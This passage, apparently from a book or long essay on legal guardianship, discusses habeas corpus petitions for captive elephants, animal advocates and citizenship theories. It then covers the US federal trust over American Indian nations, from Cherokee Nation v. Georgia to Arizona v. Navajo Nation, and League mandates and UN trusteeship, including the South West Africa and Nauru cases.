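Since 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, has instead petitioned for habeas corpus on behalf of chimpanzees and elephants. Gerald Gault's parents sought the same writ for their son. The group's best-known client is Happy, an Asian elephant who was captured in the wild when she was about one. She arrived at the Bronx Zoo in 1977 and lived for 25 years with an elephant called Grumpy, until two other elephants attacked Grumpy so badly that the zoo put her down. Happy's next companion fell ill and died in 2006. After that, the zoo kept Happy apart from its other elephants.

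The group did not claim that the zoo had broken any welfare law. It asked for Happy's transfer to a sanctuary, arguing that such an intelligent and autonomous animal has a right to liberty. New York's highest court refused by five votes to two. Chief Judge DiFiore's majority opinion in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny* (2022) gave several reasons:

- The writ protects humans "because they are humans", so an animal's intelligence makes no difference.
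- Animals cannot bear legal duties, which courts often connect with having legal rights.
- The writ secures release from unlawful confinement, and Happy would only have moved from one lawful confinement to another.
- A ruling for Happy would threaten farming, medical research and pet ownership, and courts would have no clear way to decide which species qualified.
- Such a large change should come from the legislature.

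Judge Rowan Wilson's dissent contains the best argument against the refusal. He pointed out that courts had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people when the law treated them as property, and to help wives and children who had almost no legal rights of their own. A court therefore cannot reject a petition merely because the prisoner lacks a recognised right to liberty, since courts came to recognise that right partly through the writ. A lack of legal duties does not rule out a petition either, since infants have none. Judges had also used the writ to move children from a bad custodian to a better one, which is close to what Happy's lawyers wanted. DiFiore called the comparison with enslaved people "odious", but Wilson was comparing what the courts had done, not the captives.

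Wilson was less convincing about where the principle would stop. He thought that claims for farm animals and pets would fail because breeding had suited them to confinement. The majority replied that cows, pigs and chickens routinely live in conditions "far more restrictive" than Happy's. The worse treatment of other animals is an odd reason to refuse Happy a hearing, but it explains why judges would rather leave the question to a legislature.

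His remedy might also have achieved less than it seems. At a hearing, he would have weighed Happy's interest in leaving against the benefits of her confinement for the zoo and society, much as a judge weighs an animal's interests against human purposes in the test of unnecessary suffering. Happy might have won because the zoo had already decided to end its elephant programme and so had little use for her, but an elephant at a zoo with a thriving programme would have a weaker case.

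### Elephants in other states

In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court unanimously rejected a habeas petition for five elderly elephants. Colorado's habeas statute applies to "any person", and the judges thought legislators would have mentioned elephants if they had wanted to include them. This is a stronger ground than New York's, where judges define the reach of the writ. The trial court had accepted, for the sake of argument, that the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary, but it found their confinement lawful because a broad set of laws lets zoos display animals. The trial court also refused to accept the Nonhuman Rights Project as next friend because the group had not shown that it could speak for the elephants better than the zoo could.

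Courts have continued to reject cases brought on behalf of animals. In July 2026, the Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear a case about chimpanzees (Pluta, 2026, *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo*). In Pittsburgh, a judge issued a habeas corpus order for five elephants in January, then dismissed the petition in February. An appeal court upheld the dismissal in October. Judge Kunselman's order in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh* (2026) described the elephants as "chattels", meaning movable property, with no right to habeas corpus.

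Hawaii's Supreme Court agreed to consider the same question about Mari and Vaigai, two elephants who have shared an enclosure of about 1.5 acres at the Honolulu Zoo for more than thirty years. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants* reports that Justice Sabrina McKenna worried about a "slippery slope" at the argument on 9 November 2026. According to Antena 3's *Elefanții Mari si Vaigai au ajuns la Curtea Supremă*, she asked about octopuses and insects, and Justice Todd Eddins asked whether an intelligent alien in human captivity could seek the writ. The alien is a good test of the New York rule, which would deny it the writ no matter how well it argued its case.

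In *Why captive elephants deserve their day in court* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Harvard law professor and Athar Minallah, a former justice of Pakistan's Supreme Court, urged the Hawaii court to rule for the elephants. They argued that judges made the common law and have a responsibility to develop it as knowledge changes. Minallah had done so in Islamabad in 2020, when he ordered a zoo elephant moved to a sanctuary. In 2016, an Argentine court had granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee called Cecilia.

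### Giving animals a representative

Some governments have appointed people to speak for animals without declaring animals to be persons. From 1992 the Swiss canton of Zurich had an animal advocate, a lawyer who represented animals' interests in criminal cases and could read the files and appeal. The last advocate, Antoine Goetschel, lost his best-known case, in which he argued that an angler had been cruel to a pike by taking about ten minutes to land it. In March 2010 about 70% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to require such an advocate in every canton. Zurich abolished its post later that year and gave the work to its veterinary office.

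Since 2016, Connecticut judges have been able to appoint an advocate in animal cruelty cases, under a statute named after Desmond, a dog whose owner beat and killed him. The advocates are volunteer lawyers and supervised law students, who investigate, write reports and make recommendations. This helps prosecutors, who may have little time for animal cases. But the statute covers only cats and dogs, the judge need not appoint anyone, and the advocate represents "the interests of justice" rather than the animal as a client.

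The UK's Animal Sentience Committee, which Parliament created in 2022, reviews policy rather than individual cases. It can report on whether ministers have had "all due regard" to the effects of a policy on animals' welfare, and the responsible minister must reply to Parliament within three months. Its remit includes octopuses, crabs and lobsters as well as vertebrates. The committee cannot block a policy, and a minister may still go ahead with one that harms animals after considering the harm.

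None of these representatives can start a civil lawsuit in an animal's name, although New Zealand lets the guardians of a river sue in the river's name. Voters and legislators can also abolish the representatives' positions, as happened to Goetschel's.

### Reform, abolition or citizenship

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether better welfare laws could ever be enough. The political theorist Robert Garner defends welfare reform because it can reduce suffering now, while most people still eat meat. The European Union's ban on barren battery cages, which took full effect in 2012, changed the housing of hundreds of millions of hens without changing their legal status. Reformers can also ask for better enforcement, such as a right for private citizens to sue under the American Act.

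Gary Francione, an American law professor, thinks reform cannot succeed while animals are property. He argued in *Animals, Property, and the Law* (1995) that when a court weighs an owner's interests against those of the animal he owns, the owner almost always wins. In his view, cruelty laws mostly prohibit suffering that brings the owner no benefit. He wants people to stop using animals altogether and to stop breeding domesticated ones, while caring for those already alive.

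The exemptions for farming and the Pennsylvania court's references to chattels support his argument. But property status doesn't settle every case. The farmer in *Ford v Wiley* owned his cattle and still lost, and New York judges may now consider a pet's best interests when a couple divorces. Having no owner doesn't protect an animal much either, since the British Act excludes animals living in the wild. The deeper problem seems to be that people profit from harming animals, and changing the animals' legal status would help only if it stopped people from doing so.

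In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka accept much of Francione's criticism but reject his remedy, the extinction of domesticated animals. They think people owe dogs, cows and chickens membership in human society because people brought them into it and made them dependent. They propose to treat domesticated animals as citizens, with rights to residence, medical care and representation in political decisions. Wild animals would belong to sovereign communities of their own, and undomesticated animals that live among people, such as pigeons and rats, would be residents but not citizens.

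A cow cannot vote or follow a debate, but Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that animals can act on their own preferences with help from people who know them well enough to understand those preferences. This idea, supported decision-making, comes from the disability movement. A dog shows which companions he likes and where he wants to walk, and someone who lives with him can learn to recognize these preferences. Extending supported decision-making to other species would give animals a say that neither welfare law nor Francione's proposal offers.

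It is hard to tell what an animal wants. Relatives often misjudge what a patient would want, even though they can talk to the patient beforehand. An animal's choices also depend on its past experience. When the biologist Marian Dawkins let hens choose between a battery cage and an outdoor run in the 1970s, hens accustomed to cages tended to choose the cage at first and came to prefer the run only after experiencing it.

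The person who knows an animal best may also gain from misreading it. A farmer may understand his pigs better than any campaigner, but he earns his living by selling them. The keepers of Happy the elephant had looked after her for years and predicted that a move would distress her, but they worked for the zoo, which opposed the move. The Nonhuman Rights Project had no stake in the zoo's elephant exhibit, but its experts described elephants in general, not Happy's own circumstances.

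## The federal trust over American Indian nations

American Indian nations were governing themselves and signing treaties when judges first compared them to wards. No court had found them incapable of managing their own affairs. The comparison nevertheless helped justify federal control of their land and money, and later led to duties that tribes could sometimes enforce against the government.

### How nations became wards

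By the 1820s the Cherokee Nation had its own legislature and courts, and a constitution modelled on the U.S. Constitution. Georgia wanted the Cherokees' land. In 1828 and 1829 the state passed laws that divided Cherokee territory among Georgia's counties, annulled Cherokee law and barred Cherokees from testifying in most cases involving white people. Federal treaties guaranteed the territory to the Cherokees, but President Andrew Jackson told them he had no power to protect them against Georgia's laws. They sued the state in the U.S. Supreme Court.

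The Supreme Court could hear *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831) only if the Cherokees were a foreign state. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that they were a state, "capable of managing its own affairs and governing itself". But they lived inside American borders and had accepted American protection by treaty, so he thought tribes were better described as "domestic dependent nations". Their relation to the United States "resembles that of a ward to his guardian". He concluded that the Cherokees could not sue.

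The Cherokees got no hearing, although a court would have let a baby sue through a representative. The federal government, their supposed guardian, had already refused to help them. A year later, in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the ruling did not save their land. In 1838 federal soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokees to move west, and perhaps 4,000 died.

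Marshall had used wardship only as a comparison, but half a century later the Court treated it as a source of power. Congress had stopped making treaties with tribes in 1871, and in 1885 it gave federal courts jurisdiction over murder and six other serious crimes between Indians on reservations. Kagama, an Indian accused of killing another on California's Hoopa Valley Reservation, argued that Congress had no authority to do this.

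In *United States v. Kagama* (1886), Justice Samuel Miller found no authority in the Constitution's text for the murder law at issue. Congress may regulate commerce with the tribes, but he thought it would be "a very strained construction" to treat a murder law as a regulation of commerce. He relied instead on the tribes' condition. He called them "the wards of the nation", dependent on it for food and political rights, and wrote that the people of the surrounding states were often their "deadliest enemies". He reasoned that the tribes' weakness gave the federal government a duty to protect them, "and with it the power" to do so.

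The danger from the states was real, as the Cherokees had learned. But Miller also admitted that the federal government's treatment of the tribes had largely caused their weakness. A probate judge would hesitate to appoint a guardian who had helped to disable the ward. Miller let the government base its authority on harm it had done, without requiring anyone to show that any particular tribe was unable to govern itself.

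### A broken treaty and a presumption of good faith

The Kiowas, Comanches and Apaches of what is now Oklahoma had tried to protect their shared reservation through the Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867, which required the signed consent of three-quarters of their adult men before they could lose any of it. In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures for an agreement to break the reservation up. Each member would get a plot, and the government would pay $2 million for most of the rest, including about 2.15 million acres fit for farming or grazing. The government's agent on the reservation, who was promised land in the same agreement, certified that the tribes had 562 adult men, which made 456 signatures enough.

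The Interior Department later found records of at least 639 adult men, so the agreement was at least 23 signatures short. The tribes also said interpreters had promised them $2.50 an acre, when the real price was about $1. In 1899 a council of 571 men asked Congress to reject the agreement. Congress cancelled the agent's land and set aside 480,000 acres as common pasture. But in 1900 it put the agreement into effect, through a bill whose title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho.

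Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued to stop it. Justice Edward White, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), declined to examine the signatures or the alleged fraud. He held that Congress could override a treaty with a tribe, as it could a treaty with a foreign country, and that enforcing the consent rule would limit Congress's power to care for the Indians. He wrote that judges "must presume that Congress acted in perfect good faith". He called the sale "a mere change in the form of investment" and said that anyone it had injured must seek relief from Congress. The Kiowas lived in a territory with no vote in Congress. Settlers had been free to claim the land since August 1901, when the case was still on appeal.

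White was right that Congress can override foreign treaties too, but a foreign country can retaliate. A private guardian who disposed of a ward's land for his own purposes would normally have to prove that the deal was fair. The decision gave Congress a guardian's power over the tribes' property without requiring that proof.

Courts have never overturned the decision, according to EBSCO's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*, although it has drawn comparisons with *Dred Scott*, the 1857 ruling that Black Americans could not be citizens. Later judges have limited it. In *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980), the Supreme Court refused to presume that Congress had acted in good faith when it took the Black Hills in 1877, and upheld an award of about $105 million. The Sioux want the land and have never accepted the money, which has grown with interest to more than $1 billion.

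### How allotment worked

Congress broke up reservations across the country in much the same way. The General Allotment Act of 1887 let the president divide a reservation into individual plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it and the state could not tax it. Then the owner received full title. The government bought the leftover land, called it surplus and opened it to settlers. Many of the policy's supporters considered themselves friends of the Indians and expected private property to turn them into prosperous farmers.

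The tribes lost the surplus land first. Then, as the trusts on individual plots ended, owners sold or mortgaged their land, were cheated out of it, or lost it for unpaid taxes. A 1906 law let the Interior Department end a trust early if it judged the owner competent, and officials did this for thousands of people, including some who had not asked. The finding of competence, which most wards would welcome, made these owners' land taxable and easier for others to acquire.

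Indian land shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, by the usual estimate. Roughly two-thirds of the loss was surplus land or land that tribes ceded. In 1934 Congress stopped allotment and extended the remaining trusts indefinitely, but it did not return the lost land. Divided ownership also became a problem on the plots still in trust. Heirs usually inherited shares of the whole plot, so after several generations a single plot could have hundreds of owners.

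### Osage oil and its guardians

The Osage of Oklahoma kept more than most tribes because, when Congress divided their reservation in 1906, they insisted on owning the oil and gas beneath it in common. Each of the 2,229 people on the tribal roll received a headright, an equal share of the income. In 1923 the tribe took in more than $30 million, according to David Grann's history *Killers of the Flower Moon* (2017).

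The government decided that many Osage could not be trusted with their own money. A county court could appoint a guardian for an Osage adult who lacked a certificate of competency from the Interior Department, and from 1921 adults without a certificate could normally draw no more than $1,000 of their money every three months. Officials relied heavily on ancestry, so a person who ran a household and spoke two languages could still be classed as incompetent. People with only Osage ancestors nearly always had guardians, while those with some white ancestry often did not.

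The guardians were mostly local white lawyers, businessmen and politicians. They took fees from their wards' money, and some made more by selling their wards goods at inflated prices. Grann cites a government study's estimate that guardians had stolen at least $8 million from Osage accounts before 1925. April Parks had similar opportunities in Las Vegas ninety years later, but a court had at least nominally considered whether each of her wards needed help.

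Headrights also passed by inheritance, so an Osage woman's death could enrich her husband or his family. William Hale was a rancher whose nephew Ernest had married an Osage woman, Mollie Burkhart. Hale arranged the murders of several of Mollie's relatives so that she would inherit their headrights. Her sister Anna was shot in 1921. In 1923 a bomb killed another sister, Rita, along with Rita's husband and their servant. Local officials solved none of these crimes, and the tribe asked Washington for help. Federal agents eventually built a case against Hale, and he and several accomplices, including Ernest, went to prison.

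Officials counted about two dozen murders, but Grann thinks there were many more. He found a government register of guardians in which someone had written "Dead" beside many of the wards' names. The register cannot prove that these wards were murdered, and the killers in the proven plots were after inheritances rather than guardians' fees. But the doctors, lawyers and merchants most likely to notice a suspicious death often made money from Osage wards, which may be one reason so few spoke up.

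In 1925 Congress barred non-Osage people from inheriting headrights from anyone with half or more Osage ancestry. A court ended Mollie Burkhart's guardianship in 1931, when she was in her forties.

### Suing the trustee

Tribes had little chance of making the government answer for any of this in court. Nobody can sue the United States without its consent, and in 1863 Congress barred claims based on Indian treaties from the Court of Claims, which heard most money claims against the government. A tribe then had to persuade Congress to pass a special law for its case, which could take decades. From the early 1870s it also needed the approval of the Interior Department, part of the government it wanted to sue, to hire a lawyer. Britney Spears could not choose her own lawyer at first either, but a judge made that choice for her.

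In 1946 Congress set up the Indian Claims Commission to hear old grievances and let tribes bring new claims without a special law. The commission could award money but could not return land. In 1966 Congress opened the ordinary federal courts to tribes' claims under treaties and federal law.

The largest case concerned individual Indians. The Interior Department collected rent and royalties on land still in trust and was supposed to pass them on through an account for each owner. Elouise Cobell, a banker from the Blackfeet Nation in Montana, could not get officials to explain what the accounts should contain. In 1996 she sued on behalf of about 300,000 account holders. She first asked for an accounting, a statement of what the trustee had received, paid out and still held.

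The government could not provide an accounting. Many records were missing, and the Treasury destroyed 162 boxes of documents during the case. In 1999 Judge Royce Lamberth held that the government had breached its duties as trustee, and an appeal court largely agreed. He also held two cabinet members in contempt for failing to hand over records. His criticism of the Interior Department became so fierce that the appeal court took him off the case in 2006. His successor, James Robertson, decided in 2008 that a full accounting was impossible with the money Congress was willing to spend, and awarded $455.6 million. The appeal court overturned that decision and told the department to do the best accounting it could afford.

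The two sides settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion, and Congress approved the deal a year later. About $1.5 billion went to the account holders, many of whom received less than $2,000. Most of the rest was for buying shares in the plots that had many owners and returning them to tribes. Cobell died in 2011, before the payments began.

No one can say whether the settlement was fair, because no one established how much was missing. An ordinary trustee who fails to keep proper records must bear the resulting doubt. Here, much of that burden fell on the account holders, who could not prove what they had lost.

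### What the government still owes

Since Cobell's settlement, the Supreme Court has made it harder to hold the government to a trustee's duties. The Interior Department develops the natural resources on the Jicarilla Apache Nation's reservation in New Mexico and manages the proceeds. The tribe sued for mismanagement and asked to see the legal advice that officials had received about its money. A private trustee generally has to show such advice to its beneficiaries. According to *The unique trust relationship between the U.S. and Indian Tribes* (Matheson, 2011), the Court ruled seven to one in 2011 that the government did not have to.

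Turtle Talk's *SCOTUS Reverses & Remands in U.S. v. Jicarilla Apache Nation* (2011) quotes the majority's reasoning that the government resembles a private trustee in some ways, but that statutes, rather than the judge-made law of trusts, define its obligations to tribes. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg (2011), in *United States v. Jicarilla Apache Nation*, agreed that the government was no ordinary trustee, because it had its own interest in how officials carried out the laws on tribal affairs. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting alone, thought the statutes had created a conventional fiduciary relationship, as Matheson reports. Her conclusion seems safer for the tribe's money, because people have more need to see their trustee's legal advice when the trustee has interests of its own.

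The next major case concerned water. In 1868 the Navajos signed a treaty that let them return home from Bosque Redondo, a barren camp in New Mexico where some 2,000 of them had died in four years. The treaty made their reservation a "permanent home". Under a 1908 precedent, that includes a right to the water they need, but nobody has worked out how much that is. On parts of the reservation, as many as 91% of households lack access to water.

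Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023) describes how the Navajos lost their best chance to find out what rights they had to water from the Colorado River. When Arizona sued California over the river in 1952, the United States joined the case, partly to protect the Navajos and 24 other tribes. By 1956 the Navajos doubted that the government was representing them properly, and in 1961 they asked to join the case. The government opposed their request, arguing that it already represented the tribes' interests. It also conceded that nobody had submitted evidence for the Navajos' use of the river's main stream, and that the Court could not consider their rights without such evidence. The Court kept the Navajos out, and in 1964 it allocated water to five other tribes but not to them.

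The Navajos sued the government, asking it to assess their water needs and make a plan to meet them. They lost by five votes to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the government owes a tribe only those duties it "expressly accepts" in a treaty, statute or regulation. The 1868 treaty promised schools, seeds and a blacksmith's shop but did not promise to secure water. He also applied the reasoning of *Jicarilla* to all breach-of-trust claims, not only those for money. Water in the West is so scarce that one user's gain is often another's loss, and he thought Congress and the president should decide who gets it.

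Gorsuch answered that the tribe was not asking for pipelines. The government admitted that it held some of the Navajos' water rights in trust, and the tribe wanted to know what those rights were and whether the government was misusing them. The Navajos' lawyer had weakened this point by declining to rule out construction. But a court could have ordered only an assessment, and it is hard to see how a tribe can protect a right that nobody has measured. It is also unfair to read the treaty so strictly against the Navajos, because American officials wrote it and the Navajos negotiated through two interpreters while the army held them captive.

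The decision left other routes open. Kavanaugh said the Navajos could ask to join lawsuits over the river, as they had tried to do in 1961. But a lawyer quoted in E&E News' *Supreme Court water ruling deals blow to Navajo Nation* warned that other tribes could no longer make the government honour its treaty commitments on water. In 2024 the Navajos and two neighbouring tribes agreed to a settlement with Arizona that would provide about $5 billion, mostly for water projects, but it needed an act of Congress, which is where Lone Wolf had also been told to go.

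### Termination and the way back

Some tribes fared worse after losing the trust than they had under it. In 1953 Congress resolved to end federal supervision of Indians as soon as possible and make them subject to the same laws as other citizens. Senator Arthur Watkins, the leading advocate of this policy, known as termination, compared it to the emancipation of the slaves. United Nations trusteeship was supposed to lead territories to self-government or independence, but termination offered tribes neither. It ended federal recognition of their governments and placed their land under state law and state taxes.

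The Menominee of Wisconsin seemed well prepared for termination because they owned a large forest and a sawmill, and had recently won $8.5 million from the United States for mismanaging their timber. Watkins told them that Congress would not release the money unless they accepted termination. The tribe had more than 3,000 people, but only 174 voted at the meeting that accepted the principle, by 169 to 5. A second meeting soon reversed the vote. Congress passed the termination law anyway in 1954, and it took effect in 1961.

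The reservation became Wisconsin's newest and poorest county. Its hospital closed because the tribe could not afford to bring it up to state standards. A corporation took over the land and the mill, and began selling lakeside lots to outsiders to pay taxes. Ada Deer, a Menominee social worker, helped lead a campaign against the sales and then for restoring federal recognition. In December 1973 Congress passed the Menominee Restoration Act, which recognised the tribe again and put its land back into trust.

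When a court restores an adult ward's rights, the guardianship ends, but the Menominee regained their government and their trustee together, having campaigned for both. Termination had taken away their self-government as well as the protection of their land, so it freed them much as the 1906 law freed allotment owners.

The Indian Self-Determination and Education Assistance Act of 1975 took a better approach. It lets a tribe take over schools, clinics and other services that federal agencies run for it, with the money the government would have spent. If the arrangement fails, the tribe can hand the service back. The act also preserves the trust responsibility, so a tribe can gain control without giving up federal protection. The act left some disputes over money unresolved. In *Becerra v. San Carlos Apache Tribe* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the government must cover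 certain overhead costs when tribes spend income from insurers such as Medicare on the health programmes they run.

Many tribes defend the trust because they regard it as owed to them in exchange for land. In an 1868 treaty, the Navajos gave up their right to live on land outside their reservation in return for federal promises, and many other tribes surrendered land in similar bargains. Tribes are also unlikely to lose trust land as allotment owners lost theirs, because a state generally cannot tax it and nobody can buy it without federal approval. But the same restrictions make the land hard to borrow against and can delay a lease or a business for months, so some tribes want more control over their trust property.

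None of this depends on Indians being incapable. A bank can hold money in trust for an adult who is able to manage it, and she can sue if the bank loses it. Tribes that reject wardship object to being judged incapable and to the power that the Supreme Court derived from that judgment in *Kagama* and *Lone Wolf*, but they still want the government to look after their property and keep its promises.

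In the Navajo case, Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out the same tension, that courts had used the trust both to interpret laws in the tribes' favour and to support a power that Congress could use to eliminate their rights. He drew a different conclusion, doubting that a general trust relationship had any basis in the Constitution or in history. If the Court agreed with him, tribes could lose the argument that helps them in court, while Congress might keep its power on other grounds.

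## League mandates and United Nations trusteeship

American judges had treated Indian nations as wards by analogy. After the First World War, the victors wrote guardianship over whole peoples into a treaty and created an international body to supervise the guardians. Britain and its dominions, France, Belgium and Japan had captured Germany's colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab provinces and wanted to keep them. President Woodrow Wilson opposed annexation, so they agreed to govern these territories under "mandates" from the new League of Nations.

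### A sacred trust

*Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations*, reprinted by the United Nations, declared the well-being and development of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" to be "a sacred trust of civilization", with "advanced nations" acting as their tutors on the League's behalf. The Covenant sorted these peoples into three classes, later known as A, B and C, according to their supposed stage of development and factors such as geography and economic condition, but it set no test for whether a people could stand by itself.

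Class A covered the former Ottoman territories, such as Iraq and Syria. The Covenant provisionally recognised them as independent nations, which would receive advice until they could stand alone. Class B covered most of Germany's African colonies. The governing power, called the mandatory, ran these directly but had to prevent abuses such as the slave trade and let other League members trade there. Class C covered South West Africa and the Pacific islands, which a mandatory could govern as part of its own territory because they were small, remote or thinly populated.

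Only Class A mandates had a stated end point. They were also the only mandates for which the wishes of the people had to be "a principal consideration" in choosing the mandatory. This promise proved weak. An American commission that toured Syria in 1919 found strong opposition to French rule, but France got the mandate anyway.

Each mandatory sent the League's Council an annual report. A Permanent Mandates Commission of appointed experts, mostly from imperial powers, examined the report and questioned the mandatory's representative, but it could only advise the Council. The Council normally needed a unanimous vote, and the mandatory could vote on matters concerning the territory it administered.

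The Covenant did not mention petitions. The Council adopted rules for them on 31 January 1923, according to a League of Nations list of documents. Inhabitants had to send petitions through the mandatory, their guardian, even when they were complaining about it, and the mandatory attached its comments. In 1927 the Commission's chairman said that some petitions were not reaching Geneva. Asked in Parliament, the British government admitted that officials in one of its territories had refused to forward one (Hansard, 1927). The Norwegian explorer and League delegate Fridtjof Nansen defended petitions against mandatories who thought they undermined authority. He argued that petitions were the only way the Commission could get the information it needed, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported.

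### What publicity achieved

In 1922 the Bondelswarts, a people in South West Africa, rebelled against South African rule, partly over a tax on dogs. South Africa sent aircraft to bomb them, and its forces killed about a hundred people. According to *Status of the Inhabitants of Mandated Territory*, the Commission criticised South Africa for suppressing the rebellion harshly and failing to hold a full inquiry. The Commission had no power to punish anyone or compensate the survivors.

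Susan Pedersen, in *The Guardians* (2015), studied all fourteen mandated territories to find out what difference this kind of oversight made. She discussed her findings in the Toynbee Prize Foundation's *Guarding Empire, Mandating Statehood* (2015). She concluded that the mandatory powers generally governed these territories no better than ordinary colonies. But they had to defend their conduct in public, and nationalists, humanitarians and rival powers learned to use the forum, which gradually made empire harder to justify.

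She had been drawn to the subject after reading League and British files on child slavery in Hong Kong side by side and seeing that Britain had introduced legislation partly for propaganda and partly to keep the League from interfering. Hong Kong was a colony rather than a mandate, but its case shows how publicity could change policy without force. Publicity worked because Britain cared about its reputation and its freedom to set its own policy. It also needed an audience, which the full League Assembly helped provide until 1934 by debating the Commission's reports and so attracting press coverage. After Germany left, only the Council reviewed the reports.

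Publicity achieved little when the supervisors shared the guardian's prejudices. Pedersen points out that Western Samoa had a representative structure, a working economy and near-universal literacy. Its independence movement, the Mau, resembled those of the Baltic states, but only one member of the Commission, the Spaniard Leopoldo Palacios, saw this. The others thought agitators had misled a simple people, a view Pedersen attributes to race.

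In its own study, the League of Nations judged the system more favorably, concluding that mandatories working "under the searchlight of public opinion" had generally applied its principles and that colonial standards had also risen elsewhere. The League was judging its own work, but the historian Michael Callahan has also argued that oversight restrained Britain and France in their African mandates. The favorable and critical views are partly compatible, since a government can avoid a scandal in Geneva without improving everyday life. A reviewer in Humanity found Pedersen's argument persuasive but disputed her claim that earlier historians had treated the system dismissively.

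### What the United Nations changed

The United Nations replaced mandates with trusteeship in 1945. Chapter XII of its Charter gave every trust territory, not just the former Class A mandates, the goal of "self-government or independence", depending on its circumstances and the freely expressed wishes of its people, but set no deadline.

Supervision also became stricter on paper. Under *Chapter XIII*, the new Trusteeship Council was split evenly between trustees and other states and decided by majority vote, so no trustee could block a decision alone. Its members were government delegates rather than independent experts, which probably made them less impartial but harder to ignore. The Council could send missions to the territories and accept petitions directly.

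The United Nations' *Article 87* describes how this worked. Missions visited each region about every three years. Anyone could petition in any form, even anonymously, and some petitioners spoke to the Council in person. But the Council asked the trustee to respond, and could wait a long time for an answer. Early in 1960 it had 393 specific complaints on its agenda. It adopted resolutions on three, dropped 95 because the French Cameroons had just become independent, and left 295 unexamined because the trustees' special representatives were absent. It dealt with most of the backlog at its next session. A Soviet delegate complained that the procedure had become a formality, in which the Council often just referred petitioners to the trustee's reply.

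Eleven territories came under the system:

| Territory | Trustee | How trusteeship ended |
|---|---|---|
| British Togoland | Britain | Joined Ghana, 1957 |
| French Cameroons | France | Independent as Cameroon, 1960 |
| French Togoland | France | Independent as Togo, 1960 |
| Somaliland | Italy | Became part of Somalia, 1960 |
| British Cameroons | Britain | Divided between Nigeria and Cameroon, 1961 |
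| Tanganyika | Britain | Independent, 1961; now part of Tanzania |
| Western Samoa | New Zealand | Independent, 1962 |
| Ruanda-Urundi | Belgium | Independent as Rwanda and Burundi, 1962 |
| Nauru | Australia, Britain and New Zealand | Independent, 1968 |
| New Guinea | Australia | Became part of Papua New Guinea, 1975 |
| Pacific Islands | United States | Split into four, of which Palau left last, in 1994 |

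### South West Africa and the question of who could sue

South Africa refused to place South West Africa under trusteeship, governed it much like a province, and extended apartheid to it. The inhabitants could not take South Africa to the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes only between states. In 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members of the League, sued instead. They asked the Court to declare that apartheid violated the mandate and that South Africa still had to submit reports and forward petitions.

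The International Court of Justice decided in 1962 that it had jurisdiction, and it heard argument and witnesses for much of 1965. In *South West Africa (Liberia v. South Africa)* (1966), it then held that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal right to bring these claims. The judges split seven to seven, and the president, Sir Percy Spender of Australia, broke the tie with his casting vote.

The majority divided the mandate's terms into two kinds. Some gave rights to individual League members, which in South West Africa meant only that their missionaries could enter, travel and live there. The rest concerned the treatment of the inhabitants, and South Africa owed those duties to the League as an institution. Other members could raise a complaint in the Council or Assembly, but had no right to make demands of their own. The judges reasoned that a mandatory would otherwise have had to answer to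 40 or 50 governments with different opinions. On this reasoning, a country might have been able to sue South Africa for turning away its missionaries, but not over how South Africa treated the inhabitants.

The League had dissolved in 1946, so perhaps nobody could still enforce those duties. The Court's summary, *South-West Africa Cases (Second Phase)* (1966), addresses this objection by stating that the judges had to accept that result if the law led to it. They also refused to let any member of the international community sue in the public interest, because international law recognised no such right.

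The concern about having 50 supervisors made sense while the League had a Council to supervise the mandates, but much less once the alternative was no supervisor at all. By MacCormick's reasoning about orphans, the inhabitants' right to protection outlasted the League, and somebody else had to provide that protection. The Court left open whether the mandate had survived the League, but would not let anyone else take over the League's role in this case. AALCO, a legal organisation of Asian and African governments, complained that after so much effort and expense the Court had never reached the question of apartheid.

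The United Nations General Assembly acted instead, declaring the mandate over in October 1966, but South Africa ignored the declaration. The Security Council then asked the International Court of Justice for advice. The Court advised by 13 votes to 2, in *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), that South Africa was in the territory illegally and must leave at once, but South Africa stayed for another nineteen years.

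By then SWAPO, the territory's independence movement, had been fighting South African forces since 1966. South Africa agreed to leave in 1988, in a deal that also took Cuban troops out of Angola. The war had become expensive, sanctions were hurting South Africa's economy, and the Cold War was ending. SWAPO won an election held under United Nations supervision, and Namibia became independent in March 1990. The 1971 opinion helped to isolate South Africa and gave the United Nations a legal basis for its role, but it cannot by itself explain a withdrawal agreed 17 years later.

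### Nauru sues its former trustee

Nauru is a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres that once had rich deposits of phosphate, used in fertiliser. Australia administered it for itself, Britain and New Zealand. The three governments jointly owned the mining business and supplied cheap phosphate to farmers, mainly in Australia and New Zealand, so the trustees gained from low prices and high output at the expense of the people they were supposed to protect. Mining stripped away the soil and left a field of limestone pinnacles.

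In the 1960s Australia offered to move the Nauruans to an island off Queensland. They refused, because they wanted to remain a separate people with their own government. They bought the mining business and became independent in 1968.

As a state, Nauru could bring a case to the International Court of Justice, which South West Africa's inhabitants could not do. In 1989 it sued Australia for the cost of restoring land mined before independence. Australia argued that Nauru's local leaders had given up this claim in the agreement to buy the phosphate business. The Court rejected that argument and most of Australia's other objections in *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru (Nauru v. Australia)* (1992), and allowed the main claim to proceed.

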